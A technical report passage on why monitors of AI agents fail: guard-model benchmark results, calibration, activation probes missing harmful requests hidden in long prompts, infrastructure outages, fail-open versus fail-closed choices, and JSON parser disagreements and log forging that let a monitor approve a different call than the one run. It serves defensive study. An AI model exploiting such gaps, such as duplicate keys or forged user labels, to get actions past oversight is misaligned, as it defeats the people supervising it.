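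An F1 of 66 is less impressive than it looks, though. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested guard models on ATBench, and its accuracy and F1 figures imply that between 42% and 49% of the traces were unsafe. Flagging every trace would then give an F1 of 59 to 65. If Pham and colleagues used the same mix of traces, UniGuard and GPT-5.2 barely beat that. The chat guard models' low scores do mean that they missed nearly all the unsafe traces.

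AgentDoG's lead also calls for some caution. AgentDoG and ATBench share many authors, so AgentDoG's training data may resemble the test. StepGuard, a guard model, has an F1 of 71.2 on ATBench. Its training data may also resemble the test, because its makers chose tools and risks the way ATBench does.

### Confident errors and the review queue

To calculate calibration error, researchers sort a model's verdicts into bins by confidence. In each bin, they compare the average confidence, conf(b), with the share of correct verdicts, acc(b), then average the gaps:

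ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. If a model is 95% sure of every verdict but right only 55% of the time, its calibration error is 40 points. Llama Guard 3's error on ATBench was close to this. Every public guard model that Pham and colleagues tested had an error above 30 points on at least one of the three unfamiliar benchmarks. This includes AgentDoG, which had the highest F1 of these models on ATBench.

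This matters when a team uses the scores to decide what people review. Typically, the system blocks actions that the monitor scores as very likely harmful, allows those it scores as very likely safe, and sends the rest to a reviewer. If the monitor gives the customers.csv email a 97% probability of being safe, nobody will review it. Underconfidence is easier to notice, because the review queue grows and reviewers complain.

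Pham and colleagues tried such an arrangement. They chose a confidence threshold on familiar data so that UniGuard would decide at least 80% of cases by itself, then applied the threshold to ATBench:

| Version of UniGuard | Cases decided automatically | F1 on those cases | Cases for review, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the calibration loss | 73.26% | 74.95 | 267 |
| Without it | 34.11% | 87.54 | 659 |

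The threshold transferred much better with the calibration loss. A team with enough reviewers for 200 cases in every 1,000 could manage the 267 it would get with the loss, but not the 659 it would get without it. But the version without the calibration loss was more accurate on the cases it decided, so a team with plenty of reviewers might prefer it. The figures also combine the two types of error, so they don't show how many harmful traces either version let through.

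### Whether the format is to blame

Pham and colleagues describe ATBench as a test of an unfamiliar record format, but it also tests unfamiliar content. A chat guard model has learned to recognise things like abuse and instructions for crimes. In a harmful trace, every sentence can be polite, and the harm may be that the agent trusted a bad search result or skipped an approval. A model could parse the trace perfectly and still miss the harm because it hasn't learned that such actions are unsafe.

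Zheng and colleagues report results that help to separate the two explanations. They tested guard models on two sets of single agent steps, TS-Bench-Harm and TS-Bench-Dojo. Judging by the names, the first comes from AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful, and the second from AgentDojo, where a hostile instruction arrives in a tool's result. The table shows F1:

| Monitor | TS-Bench-Harm | TS-Bench-Dojo |
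|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.3 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 77.3 | 0.0 |
| ProGuard 7B | 82.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.4 | 90.3 |

All three chat guard models beat GPT-5.4 on the harmful requests but did very poorly on the hostile tool results. Both sets consist of agents' tool calls, so a general inability to read tool calls can't explain the difference. The most natural explanation is that the guard models recognised a kind of harm they had learned from chat, although the two sets may also differ in layout. Llama Guard 3's results on TraceSafe also suggest this.

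Guard models trained on agent traces also fail on other teams' traces. PolicyGuard had an F1 of 87.59 on its own benchmark of agent traces and 7.05 on ATBench. TS-Guard is the guard model from *ToolSafe* (2026), whose text parser failed on GPT-5.1's native tool calls. It scored 83.5 and 76.4 on the two TS-Bench sets but only 21.8 on ATBench. A monitor faces roughly the same change when its owner connects a new agent framework, so these drops are worrying whatever the reason. But PolicyGuard requires a written policy, and TS-Guard judges a single proposed step on whether the request is harmful, whether the step is linked to an attack, and whether the call itself is safe. Judging a whole ATBench trace is a different task for both, so the change in layout may have contributed little to the drops.

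Nobody seems to have published an experiment that takes labelled agent traces and changes only the field order, nesting or schema version. TraceSafe's edits change what the agent does or how the tools are defined, but not the layout. Zheng and colleagues built StepGuard's training data by keeping the first part of a trace fixed and changing the agent's next action, which shows how behaviour affects the verdict when the format stays the same. UniGuard's views change format and content together. This experiment would not be hard to build, since TraceSafe's code already inserts and deletes JSON keys and could be adapted to rename or move them. Without it, the share of missed harm that comes from format alone is unknown.

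### Classifiers that read a model's internal activations

Another kind of monitor, called a probe, is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations instead of the log. Activations are the long list of numbers that the model calculates for each token (a word or part of a word) as it processes text. Running a probe takes very little extra compute because the model calculates the activations anyway. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) applies probes to harmful agent traces, and Google uses them to detect misuse of its Gemini models.

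A probe on the agent's own model doesn't depend on logging code or an adapter, so renaming a field in the stored log can't break it. But it does depend on the form of the text the model receives. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using user prompts rather than agent logs. The prompts asked for help with cyberattacks.

The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average:

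f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here xⱼ holds the activations for token j, w holds the probe's learned weights, and n is the number of tokens. Averaging can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request has 200 tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.2, which is above zero, so the probe flags the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the same request.

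Kramár and colleagues made their long prompts in much this way, by placing a harmful request before, after or between whole collections of code. They trained most of the probes only on shorter inputs:

| Monitor | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | False positives, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
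| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with written instructions | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% |

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still spreads the weight over the whole prompt. It missed 88% of the long attacks but raised no false alarms on the long harmless prompts, so an ordinary dashboard would have shown no problem. Training on long inputs fixed this but took 22 times as much compute. Scoring each prompt by its most suspicious ten-token window worked almost as well without the extra training.

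Of the results here on chat and agent monitors, this one comes closest to testing a change of structure alone. The long prompts contained different harmful requests from the short ones, but of the same type, and the main change was the amount of harmless text around them. Flash Lite's 55% shows that a prompted language model can fail in the same way. Monitors could also fail this way when an agent log starts to include whole files in its tool results, even if no field names change.

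The multi-turn attacks are harder to interpret because their content changes along with their structure. The user starts with innocent questions and becomes openly malicious over several turns. The probes missed many of these attacks even after training on multi-turn conversations.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the cases it scores very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Passing about 8% of cases to Gemini gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. As with UniGuard's review queue, this works only if the cases the probe gets wrong have intermediate scores. A probe that averages across 900,000 tokens can give a harmful prompt a very low score, and the prompt is then never passed to the language model.

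Unlike log readers, probes are also vulnerable to a change in the agent's model, because it changes the activations they read. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The two models' activations have the same dimensions, so the probes ran without an error, but they did no better than chance. For a probe, changing the model is like a schema change that keeps every field's type but not its meaning.

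Their remedy is to describe each text by how it relates to a few hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. They measure the angle between the activations u for the new text and v for an anchor:

s(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) )

Activations differ between models, but if two models represent the same texts as similar, the angles will be similar too, and a probe trained on the angles can move from one model to the other. Bakker and Louizos measured success as the percent chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 50. On one set of unsafe chat replies, a probe scored 94.9 on the model it was trained on and 86.4 after moving to another model in the group. It scored 57.5 on GPT-OSS-20B, which was outside the group.

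They also shortened the prompt around some trivia questions without changing the questions. The transferred probes changed by about one point, while probes trained and used on a single model lost more. This is encouraging, but a trivia prompt is much simpler than a tool call, and neither this study nor Google's appears to have tested probes on tool calls with renamed or reordered fields.

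## Two detection systems broken by a change in their inputs: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

CrowdStrike in July 2024 and Cloudflare in November 2025 each caused a large outage by changing structured data that its own detector read. CrowdStrike's detector looks for signs of an attack on Windows computers, and Cloudflare's estimates whether a visitor to a website is a bot. Neither detector monitors AI agents, but both companies published detailed post-mortems, so readers can trace each failure from the original mistake to the outage. At Cloudflare, the same faulty file reached two versions of the software, and only one of them produced visible errors when it failed.

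### How CrowdStrike's detector matches patterns

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor on each computer. CrowdStrike updates the sensor's code in numbered releases, which it rolls out in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two releases behind. It sends new detection patterns separately as data files, and in July 2024 it did not roll these out in stages.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a "template type" is a set of fields, built into the sensor's code, that describe one type of activity. To write a new pattern, an engineer fills in each field with either a text pattern that the value must match or a wildcard, which accepts anything. The sensor's "content interpreter" then compares these entries with what is happening on the computer.

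A form for an agent's emails might have fields for the tool, the recipient and the attachment. A pattern to detect customer files leaving the firm would have "send_email" in the first field, any address outside ourfirm.example in the second, and "customers" in the third.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a template type for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template type defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

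Nobody noticed the missing value for almost five months. All 12 automated test cases used patterns with a wildcard in the 21st field, so the interpreter never needed that value. The first four patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, also had a wildcard there and worked as expected. Before each release, a program called the content validator checked the new pattern against the definition, which listed 21 values, and not against what the sensor supplied.

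The email rule could have the same gap. If every test case accepts any attachment, the rule will pass all its tests even when the adapter never supplies the attachment's name.

### From a missing value to a crash

The failure on July 19 went as follows:

1. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two new patterns, and one of them had a real condition in the 21st field.
2. When a program on a customer's computer next used a named pipe, the sensor prepared a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each value.
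3. The interpreter asked for the 21st address. It had no check on the length of the list, so it took whatever came next in memory and treated that as an address.
4. The code checked that the address wasn't empty, which it wasn't, and tried to read from it. The address was invalid.
5. The sensor was running inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

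CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the interpreter was designed to handle problematic patterns gracefully, but it couldn't recover from this error. The sensor had not matched its own definition since February. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) is slightly misleading because it says that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which makes the update sound like the faulty part.

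CrowdStrike withdrew the patterns after 78 minutes. By then they had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of Windows machines, but many ran critical services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

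CrowdStrike responded with a long list of fixes:

| Weakness | Fix | Status on August 6, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The build process did not compare the number of fields with the number of values | The compiler now compares them | In use since July 27 |
| The interpreter did not check the length of the list | It now checks the length, and compares it with what the pattern needs | Written; general release due by August 9 |
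| The sensor supplied 20 values | It supplies 21 | Written; general release due by August 9 |
| Tests had only wildcards in the 21st field | Tests put a real condition in every field | Done for all existing template types |
| The validator assumed 21 values | It rejects patterns that need more values than the sensor supplies | Due by August 19 |
| New patterns skipped testing once the first of their type had passed | CrowdStrike tests every new pattern | Done |
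| New patterns reached customers without a staged rollout | CrowdStrike releases them in stages, and customers can choose when and where to install them | Done, with more customer controls planned |

CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. Any one of several of these fixes would have prevented the crash, but some are better for detection than others. With only the length check, the computers would have kept running, but a pattern that needed the missing value probably couldn't have matched anything. The detection rule would then never have raised an alert, and CrowdStrike might not have noticed for months.

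### How Cloudflare's feature file grew too large

Many websites route their traffic through Cloudflare's network, which can filter out bots. A machine learning model scores each request from 1 to 99, where a low score means the visitor is probably a bot, and each customer decides what to do with the scores. A "feature file" lists the model's inputs, which are called features. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), a database query produced a new feature file every five minutes, and the network copied it to every server.

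At 11:05 UTC on November 18, 2025, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on that database. Its tables are spread over many machines. Users query a database named "default", which collects the data from underlying tables in another database, named "r0". Users could already read the r0 tables indirectly, and the change also let them see those tables' column names. Apart from the sorting, the query behind the feature file was:

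```sql
SELECT name, type
FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features';
```

The query doesn't specify a database. Before the change, it returned each column once, from "default". Afterwards, it also returned the copies in "r0". Every row still had a valid name and type, so checking rows individually would have found nothing wrong.

To save time, the software reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features. The model used about 60. Cloudflare says that the change more than doubled the number of rows and that the file went over 200, but doubling 60 gives only 120. Either the number of rows more than tripled, or the file already had more rows than the model used.

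### One bad file, two proxies

Every request passes through a program called a proxy, which runs the bot model along with other security checks. Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2, and both read the faulty file.

In FL2, the code that checked the limit returned an error, but the code that called it was written as if it never would, so the program stopped and visitors got an error page. FL raised no error and gave every request a score of zero.

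Cloudflare's *Bot scores* defines zero as "not computed" and warns that it doesn't mean a request is safe or human. Scores of 1 to 29 mean that the visitor is certainly or probably a bot. But zero is also a number below 30, so the effect depended on how each customer had written their rule:

| Customer | Result during the outage |
|---|---|
| On the new proxy | Visitors get an error page |
| On the old proxy, blocks any score below 30 | The rule blocks everyone |
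| On the old proxy, blocks scores from 1 to 29 | The rule blocks nobody, so bots get in |
| On the old proxy, no rule about scores | No change |

Cloudflare reports that customers who blocked bots would have seen "large numbers of false positives", as in the second row. The third row follows from how the scores work, though Cloudflare doesn't mention any such cases. Customers in the third row had little reason to complain, because their real visitors could still use the site.

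### Why the outage lasted three hours

Cloudflare's own timeline, in UTC, shows that detecting the problem was much faster than finding the cause:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem, and an engineer starts investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two affected services, Workers KV and Access, to an older version of the proxy |
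| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the cause, and works on restoring an earlier one |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation of new files and confirm that an old file works |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

The post-mortem's introduction gives the start of the outage as 11:20 instead of 11:28. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing similar outages, gives the outage's length as about two hours and ten minutes, but the timeline implies about three hours.

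Cloudflare's engineers took more than two hours to identify the file, partly because the failure kept disappearing. Cloudflare was updating the database cluster gradually, and the query returned duplicates only when it ran on an updated part, so every five minutes the network could receive a good file or a bad one. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on other companies' servers, coincidentally went down too. A partial migration of agents' records could cause similar confusion.

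### What the two proxies show about loud and silent failures

Comparing the two proxies is useful because they received the same file. The comparison is imperfect because they served different customers, and Cloudflare doesn't report how many customers each proxy had or how many real visitors the false scores affected.

The new proxy's errors did more immediate damage than the old proxy's zeros, but they were easier to detect. An automated test picked up the problem within three minutes of the first errors. The zeros raised no errors, so if Cloudflare had used only the old proxy, it might have had to wait for customers to complain about blocked visitors. At 13:05, engineers reduced the damage by moving two services to the old proxy, where the same fault had milder effects. The fault was harder to detect there, but the move was sensible because the team already knew that something was wrong.

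Cloudflare's email security product also failed silently that day. It lost access to a source of data on the reputation of IP addresses and continued to process mail, but became worse at detecting spam. Cloudflare observed no critical effects on customers.

In a separate post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage on December 5 in which its older proxy raised errors and its newer one kept working. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers with 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Engineers had switched off some test rules. The old proxy correctly skipped them, but then tried to store their results in an object that didn't exist, which stopped the request with an error.

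### Cloudflare's fixes

After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, to add more global switches for turning features off, and to review how each part of the proxy handles errors. In the December plan, the company also said that customers would probably have been spared if the code that read the file had fallen back on safe default settings, or if the proxy had let traffic through when the bot model failed.

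Cloudflare finished this work in 2026. If the bot model receives a file that it can't read, it now keeps using the previous one, an approach Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no previous file, it lets the traffic through. Most internal configuration changes now roll out gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if it detects a problem.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both released new code in stages but distributed data files without the same precautions, even though a bad data file can stop a program just as bad code can. An agent monitor's rules, written instructions and field mappings are also data, and a team may be tempted to edit them without a staged release.

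Gradual rollout works only if the team tracks a metric that the failure changes. By tracking errors, the team would have stopped the November file on the new proxy. On the old proxy, it would have needed another metric, such as the share of requests with a score of zero.

### Stopping or continuing when the monitor can block an agent

A monitor "fails open" if actions go ahead when it can't give a verdict, and "fails closed" if they stop. Failing open suits Cloudflare's bot model, because admitting some bots for an hour usually does less harm than closing a website. Cloudflare's Access product, which controls who can log in to private applications, failed closed in November, so people it couldn't authenticate got an error page instead of the application. A monitor of an agent's actions has to handle actions that suit each approach, since one tool call might look up the weather and the next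 might send out a customer list.

An agent monitor that receives a faulty rules file could keep using its previous configuration, as Cloudflare now does. This wouldn't help with a tool call in an unfamiliar format, because the call has no earlier version to check instead.

Companies differ on whether an agent should proceed when its monitor fails. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, can send each proposed tool call to an outside monitor. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, the agent proceeds if it gets no decision within one second. It also proceeds by default if the monitor returns an error, though an administrator can choose to block instead. Microsoft says such a monitor can stop, for example, an email that shares too much information. If the nested version of the email record made the monitor return an error, the default setting would let the agent send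 customers.csv.

Claude Code mostly fails closed, as it does when a verdict is unreadable. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, if the monitor is overloaded, Claude Code doesn't approve the action and tells the agent to try again shortly. If the transcript is too long for the monitor, Claude Code asks the user to decide, or ends the run if no user is present. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's coding agent, Codex, reports monitor timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe.

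These settings apply only when the software detects that the monitor has failed. If the monitor's code treats a missing recipient as "no outside recipient" and returns "allow", the agent sends the email whether the administrator chose to fail open or closed. Cloudflare's old proxy had the same problem, because customers' rules treated the zero as an ordinary score.

When the software does know, the right choice depends on the costs. Let p be the share of unreadable actions that are harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful one through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Failing closed is cheaper if

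p × H > (1 − p) × B

If one unreadable email in 10,000 is harmful, failing closed interrupts 9,999 harmless emails for each harmful one it stops. That is worthwhile if a leak does more harm than 9,999 interruptions, which is plausible for a leaked customer database but not for a leaked lunch invitation. This assumes that the share of unreadable emails that are harmful stays the same. If the monitor fails open and an attacker learns how to produce records it can't read, that share could rise quickly.

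The harm done by an interruption, B, is also greater than it seems, because people who are interrupted too often may turn the monitor off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review. The monitor approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. If it had been unable to read them and had failed closed, it would have stopped all 720, about 100 times as many. Before OpenAI introduced this monitor, users had to approve such actions themselves, and some avoided the prompts by giving Codex full access or allowing every command that began with "python".

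An obvious compromise is to ask the user to decide, though users may not be very good at it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode rejected 89% of the same commands. After 50 or more prompts, testers rejected only about 5%. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but real users also approve 97% of prompts.

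Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If blocks caused by unreadable verdicts count towards those limits, a persistent format problem would soon leave the decisions to the user.

Failing closed disrupts less work if a team applies it only to risky actions. In Claude Code, file reads, searches and edits inside the working folder don't go through the monitor, so they continue when it fails. The email agent could keep reading orders and drafting replies while its outgoing mail waits in a queue. A monitor that reads stored logs can't stop an action that has already happened, but it can send every record it can't parse to a person for review instead of marking the record safe.

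## When two programs read the same record differently

Two programs can parse the same record without an error and still get different values for the same field. Schema drift can cause this by accident, and someone who controls part of the record's text can cause it on purpose. The evidence in this section comes from a database, software libraries (including one that carries agents' tool calls) and the JSON standards. None of it comes from tests of monitors of agent logs.

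### The repeated key in CouchDB

CouchDB is an open-source database that stores its records as JSON. In 2017 it had two JSON parsers, one in the Erlang language and one in JavaScript, which disagreed about objects that contained the same key twice. Here is a harmless object of that kind:

```json
{"colour": "red", "colour": "blue"}
```

The JavaScript parser kept the last value, blue. Code that relied on the Erlang parser got the first one, red.

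CouchDB also keeps its user accounts as JSON records. Each has a "roles" field that determines what the user may do, and ordinary users aren't allowed to give themselves roles. Apache CouchDB's advisory *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) describes what happened when an account record had two "roles" keys. CouchDB used the second key to decide whether to accept the record, but the first to decide what the new user could do. A record with harmless roles in the second key could therefore pass the permission check and still make the user an administrator through the first.

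The flaw affected every version of CouchDB at the time. OSV's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), an entry in a public database of security flaws, lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10. Combined with a second flaw, it let an ordinary user run commands on the server. CouchDB's developers fixed it in versions 1.7.1 and 2.1.1 by making the Erlang parser take the last key too.

This fix made the two parsers agree, which was enough to protect CouchDB's own permission check. But it didn't make CouchDB reject repeated keys, so a separate program that reads the same record, such as a monitor, could still take the first value.

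MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public list of software weaknesses, calls this type an "interpretation conflict". According to MITRE D3FEND's *Interpretation Conflict*, it occurs when one product handles an input differently from another and then acts on an incorrect reading of the other's state. The University of Bamberg's *CWE-436 Interpretation Conflict*, a longer version of the entry, adds that the weakness is common in firewalls, anti-virus programs and other intermediaries that monitor or block traffic. An agent monitor is also an intermediary. If it parses a tool call separately from the program that runs the call, it can approve an email to one recipient while the program sends it to another.

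### Why the JSON standard permits this

Both of CouchDB's parsers complied with RFC 8259, the internet standard that defines JSON. Its editor, Bray (2017), writes in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* that the names within an object "SHOULD be unique". In an RFC, SHOULD marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so an object with repeated names is still legal. Bray calls the behaviour of software that receives such an object "unpredictable". Many parsers report only the last value, while some report an error and some report all the values.

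The recommendation against repeated names is older than RFC 8259. Bray discovered that they were legal and complained in a blog post, *JSON Lesson* (2013). JSON had three definitions at the time. One didn't cover repeated names, another discouraged them, and under the third, in the JavaScript standard, later values overwrote earlier ones.

In June 2013, Crockford, who wrote the original JSON RFC, lamented in a mailing-list discussion that some people had read SHOULD as "DON'T HAVE TO" (*JSON Duplicate Keys*, 2013). He thought it was impossible to change the word to MUST. One compromise in the discussion was that parsers should reject repeated keys and, if they didn't, must take the last one. A participant objected that taking the last key would let someone overwrite another person's data. RFC 8259 did not adopt the compromise, and its wording still stands. In October 2025 a reader reported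 that wording as an error because ECMA-404, another JSON standard, has no such recommendation, but the report was rejected the next day (RFC Editor, *RFC Errata*, 2025).

Parser limits, like repeated names, can make two programs read the same record differently. RFC 8259 lets parsers limit the size of a record, the depth of its nesting and the precision of its numbers. Python reads 9007199254740993 exactly, but JavaScript normally reads it as 9007199254740992 because its ordinary numbers can't represent every integer that large. If those digits were an account number, a monitor written in JavaScript could check the wrong account.

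### Two stricter kinds of JSON

I-JSON, short for "Internet JSON", is a restricted form of JSON that removes most of these ambiguities. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) allows receivers to reject any message that breaks its rules, and protocol designers can require them to do so. Canonical JSON goes further and gives each piece of data a single written form. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines one such form, designed for digital signatures. The RFC is informational and is not an official internet standard.

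| Feature | JSON (RFC 8259) | I-JSON (RFC 7493) | Canonical JSON (RFC 8785) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated names | Advises against them | Forbids them | Forbids them |
| Order of fields | Parsers may hide or show it | Has no meaning | Sorts fields by name |
| Spaces between items | Allows them | Allows them | Removes them |
| Very large or precise numbers | Warns that parsers may differ | Recommends writing them as strings | Recommends writing them as strings |
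| Broken Unicode characters | Allows them, with unpredictable results | Forbids them | Requires an error |

I-JSON bans repeated names and compares names after converting escaped characters, so the same name spelled two ways still counts as a repeat. Switching from JSON to a binary format doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) presents a formally verified parser for CBOR, a binary format similar to JSON, and warns that a developer who treats an object as a simple list of pairs can let duplicates in.

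In the I-JSON document, Bray recommends a "Must-Ignore" policy, under which a program that finds an unknown field continues as if the field weren't there. This lets designers add fields without breaking older software, but it is a poor fit for monitors. If a mail tool gained a "bcc" field, a monitor with this policy would check the visible recipient and ignore the hidden one. A monitor can keep working when it finds an unknown field, but it should also report the field to its owner.

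### One record before and after canonicalization

Here is a harmless tool call that records a delivery:

```json
{
  "name": "record_delivery",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": "Caf\u00e9 Nord",
    "weights_kg": [4.50, 2e1],
    "date": "2026-11-03"
  }
}
```

And the same call in canonical form:

```json
{"arguments":{"date":"2026-11-03","supplier":"Café Nord","weights_kg":[4.5,20]},"name":"record_delivery"}
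```

The fields are now in alphabetical order at both levels, the spaces between items are gone, and each number and character is in its standard form. The two weights stay in their original order because order matters in a JSON list. Any program that follows the same rules will produce exactly this text, whatever the original field order and spacing.

The canonical form is harder for people to read. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of an address where sorting puts the city before the person's name, and they note that a single long line is inconvenient for debugging. A team would probably want to keep the original record as well, which is also better evidence after an incident because canonicalization can round numbers.

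A program has to check for repeated names before it canonicalizes a record. The sample code in RFC 8785 starts from an object that a parser has already produced. In JavaScript, the parser keeps only the last value for a repeated name, so the canonical record shows no sign of the repetition. Rundgren and colleagues therefore tell applications that verify signatures to check first that the data follows I-JSON, and to stop if it doesn't.

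Canonicalization doesn't help with most of the changes in earlier sections. If "to" becomes "recipient" or moves inside another object, the canonical record changes too. Arguments in a quoted string stay in the string, and the fields inside it are not sorted. Canonicalization also can't detect when a field keeps its name but changes its meaning. Some text that looks identical remains different, because Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the rules preserve whichever form the record used.

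Comparing hashes of the canonical form can help a team find parser disagreements. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text, and different texts almost certainly give different codes. Suppose the agent program hashes the canonical form of the call it is about to run, and the monitor hashes the canonical form of the call it has just approved. If the hashes differ, the programs have read different calls, and the agent program can refuse to proceed. Each program must hash the result of its own parsing, because hashes of the raw text will match even when the parsers disagree.

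### A similar flaw in software for tool calls

The closest case to an agent monitor involves the Model Context Protocol's Go library. GitHub's security advisory *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) explains that the library ignored capitalization in field names, so it would accept "Method" where the protocol requires "method". A policy layer that looked for the exact name might have missed a message that the library then acted on. The protocol's Python and TypeScript libraries would have rejected the same message.

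The maintainers replaced the parser in version 1.3.1, but the new one also treated some different field names as equal. According to a second advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj*, if a message contained two such fields, the later one could override the intended one. Version 1.4.1 fixed this. The advisories describe possible attacks but don't report any actual ones. The second flaw shows why a team should test how a new parser handles odd names before relying on it, even if the old parser was clearly worse.

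Go's standard JSON package, which had caused the original problem, also accepts repeated names. Tsai, Martí and colleagues (2025) argued in *A new experimental Go API for JSON* that a parser should reject them by default, and cited the CouchDB flaw as an example of the danger. Go 1.27, released in August 2026, includes a new package that rejects them by default. But the old package keeps its behaviour so that existing programs continue to work (Go, 2026). A monitor that uses the old package will therefore still accept repeated names after its owner upgrades Go.

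### Text that looks like part of the log

A single parser can also misread a log if it can't detect where a value ends and the log's own structure begins. Many programs write one event per line. If a value contains a line break, as an ordinary two-line delivery note does, and the program copies it unchanged, the rest of the value starts a new line, which the parser may treat as a separate event.

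The deliberate version is called log injection or log forging. MITRE's *CWE-117* explains that an attacker might add false entries, hide their own activity or make someone else look responsible. If software processes the log automatically, the attacker might also make the file unreadable.

The main defence is escaping, which means writing special characters as codes that the reader later converts back. The JSON standard requires this for quotation marks, backslashes and control characters such as line breaks. The two-line note then stays inside its field:

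```json
{"note": "Two boxes arrived.\nOne was damaged."}
```

A proper JSON library does this automatically. The risk returns if a developer builds records by joining text by hand, or if a library's escaping is incomplete. GitHub's *@logtape/syslog* (2026) describes a logging library that escaped quotation marks and backslashes in values but not line breaks, and did not check field names. Both bugs affected only an optional setting, but they show that escaping must cover every special character in the output format, in names as well as values.

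A secure-coding guide from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, also recommends checking values against a list of allowed characters. Its example allows only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks in usernames. An agent program could check tool names and identifiers the same way. The body of an email may legitimately contain almost any character, so the program has to rely on escaping for that field.

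### Defences for agent logs

Each weakness has a matching defence, though none of the defences is complete:

| Weakness | Defence | What the defence doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor and the agent program parse a call separately | One shared parser reads the call, and both programs use the result | Mistakes in the shared parser affect both |
| A record contains the same key twice | The parser rejects the record | Two different names with the same meaning |
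| A value contains characters that the log uses for structure | The logging code escapes names and values | Later code that removes the escaping |
| Text from the agent could pass for a label, such as who wrote a message | Only trusted code writes the labels | False statements inside the message |

Sharing a parser is easiest when the monitor runs before the action. The agent program can parse the call once, give the result to the monitor, run exactly that call if the monitor approves it, and write the log from the same result. A monitor that reads stored logs usually has to parse them again, perhaps in another programming language, so it depends more on records that follow a strict format.

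When a record stores arguments as a quoted string, a program has to parse the record first and then the string inside it. The agent's logging code writes the outer record, but the language model writes the text of the arguments. A check for repeated keys in the outer record treats that text as one ordinary string and won't find duplicates inside it, so the text needs its own check. MITRE also advises decoding data fully before checking it, since decoding it again afterwards could introduce something dangerous that the check never examined.

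Before switching to a strict parser, a team can measure how many legitimate records it would reject. Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide* describes a tool, jsonsplit, that runs the old and new parsers on the same production data, reports any differences and still returns the old parser's result. This roughly doubles the computation needed for parsing, but the tool can check a random sample instead of every record. After switching, the team must still decide what to do with rejected records. A live monitor could block the call and tell the agent to send it again in a valid form.

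The labels matter most when a monitor judges whether the user consented to an action. Claude Code's monitor relies heavily on what the user has said, so if text from a web page could pass as a user's message, it might appear to authorise an action. The agent program can identify the source of each message and should record it in a separate field that neither the model nor a tool can write to.

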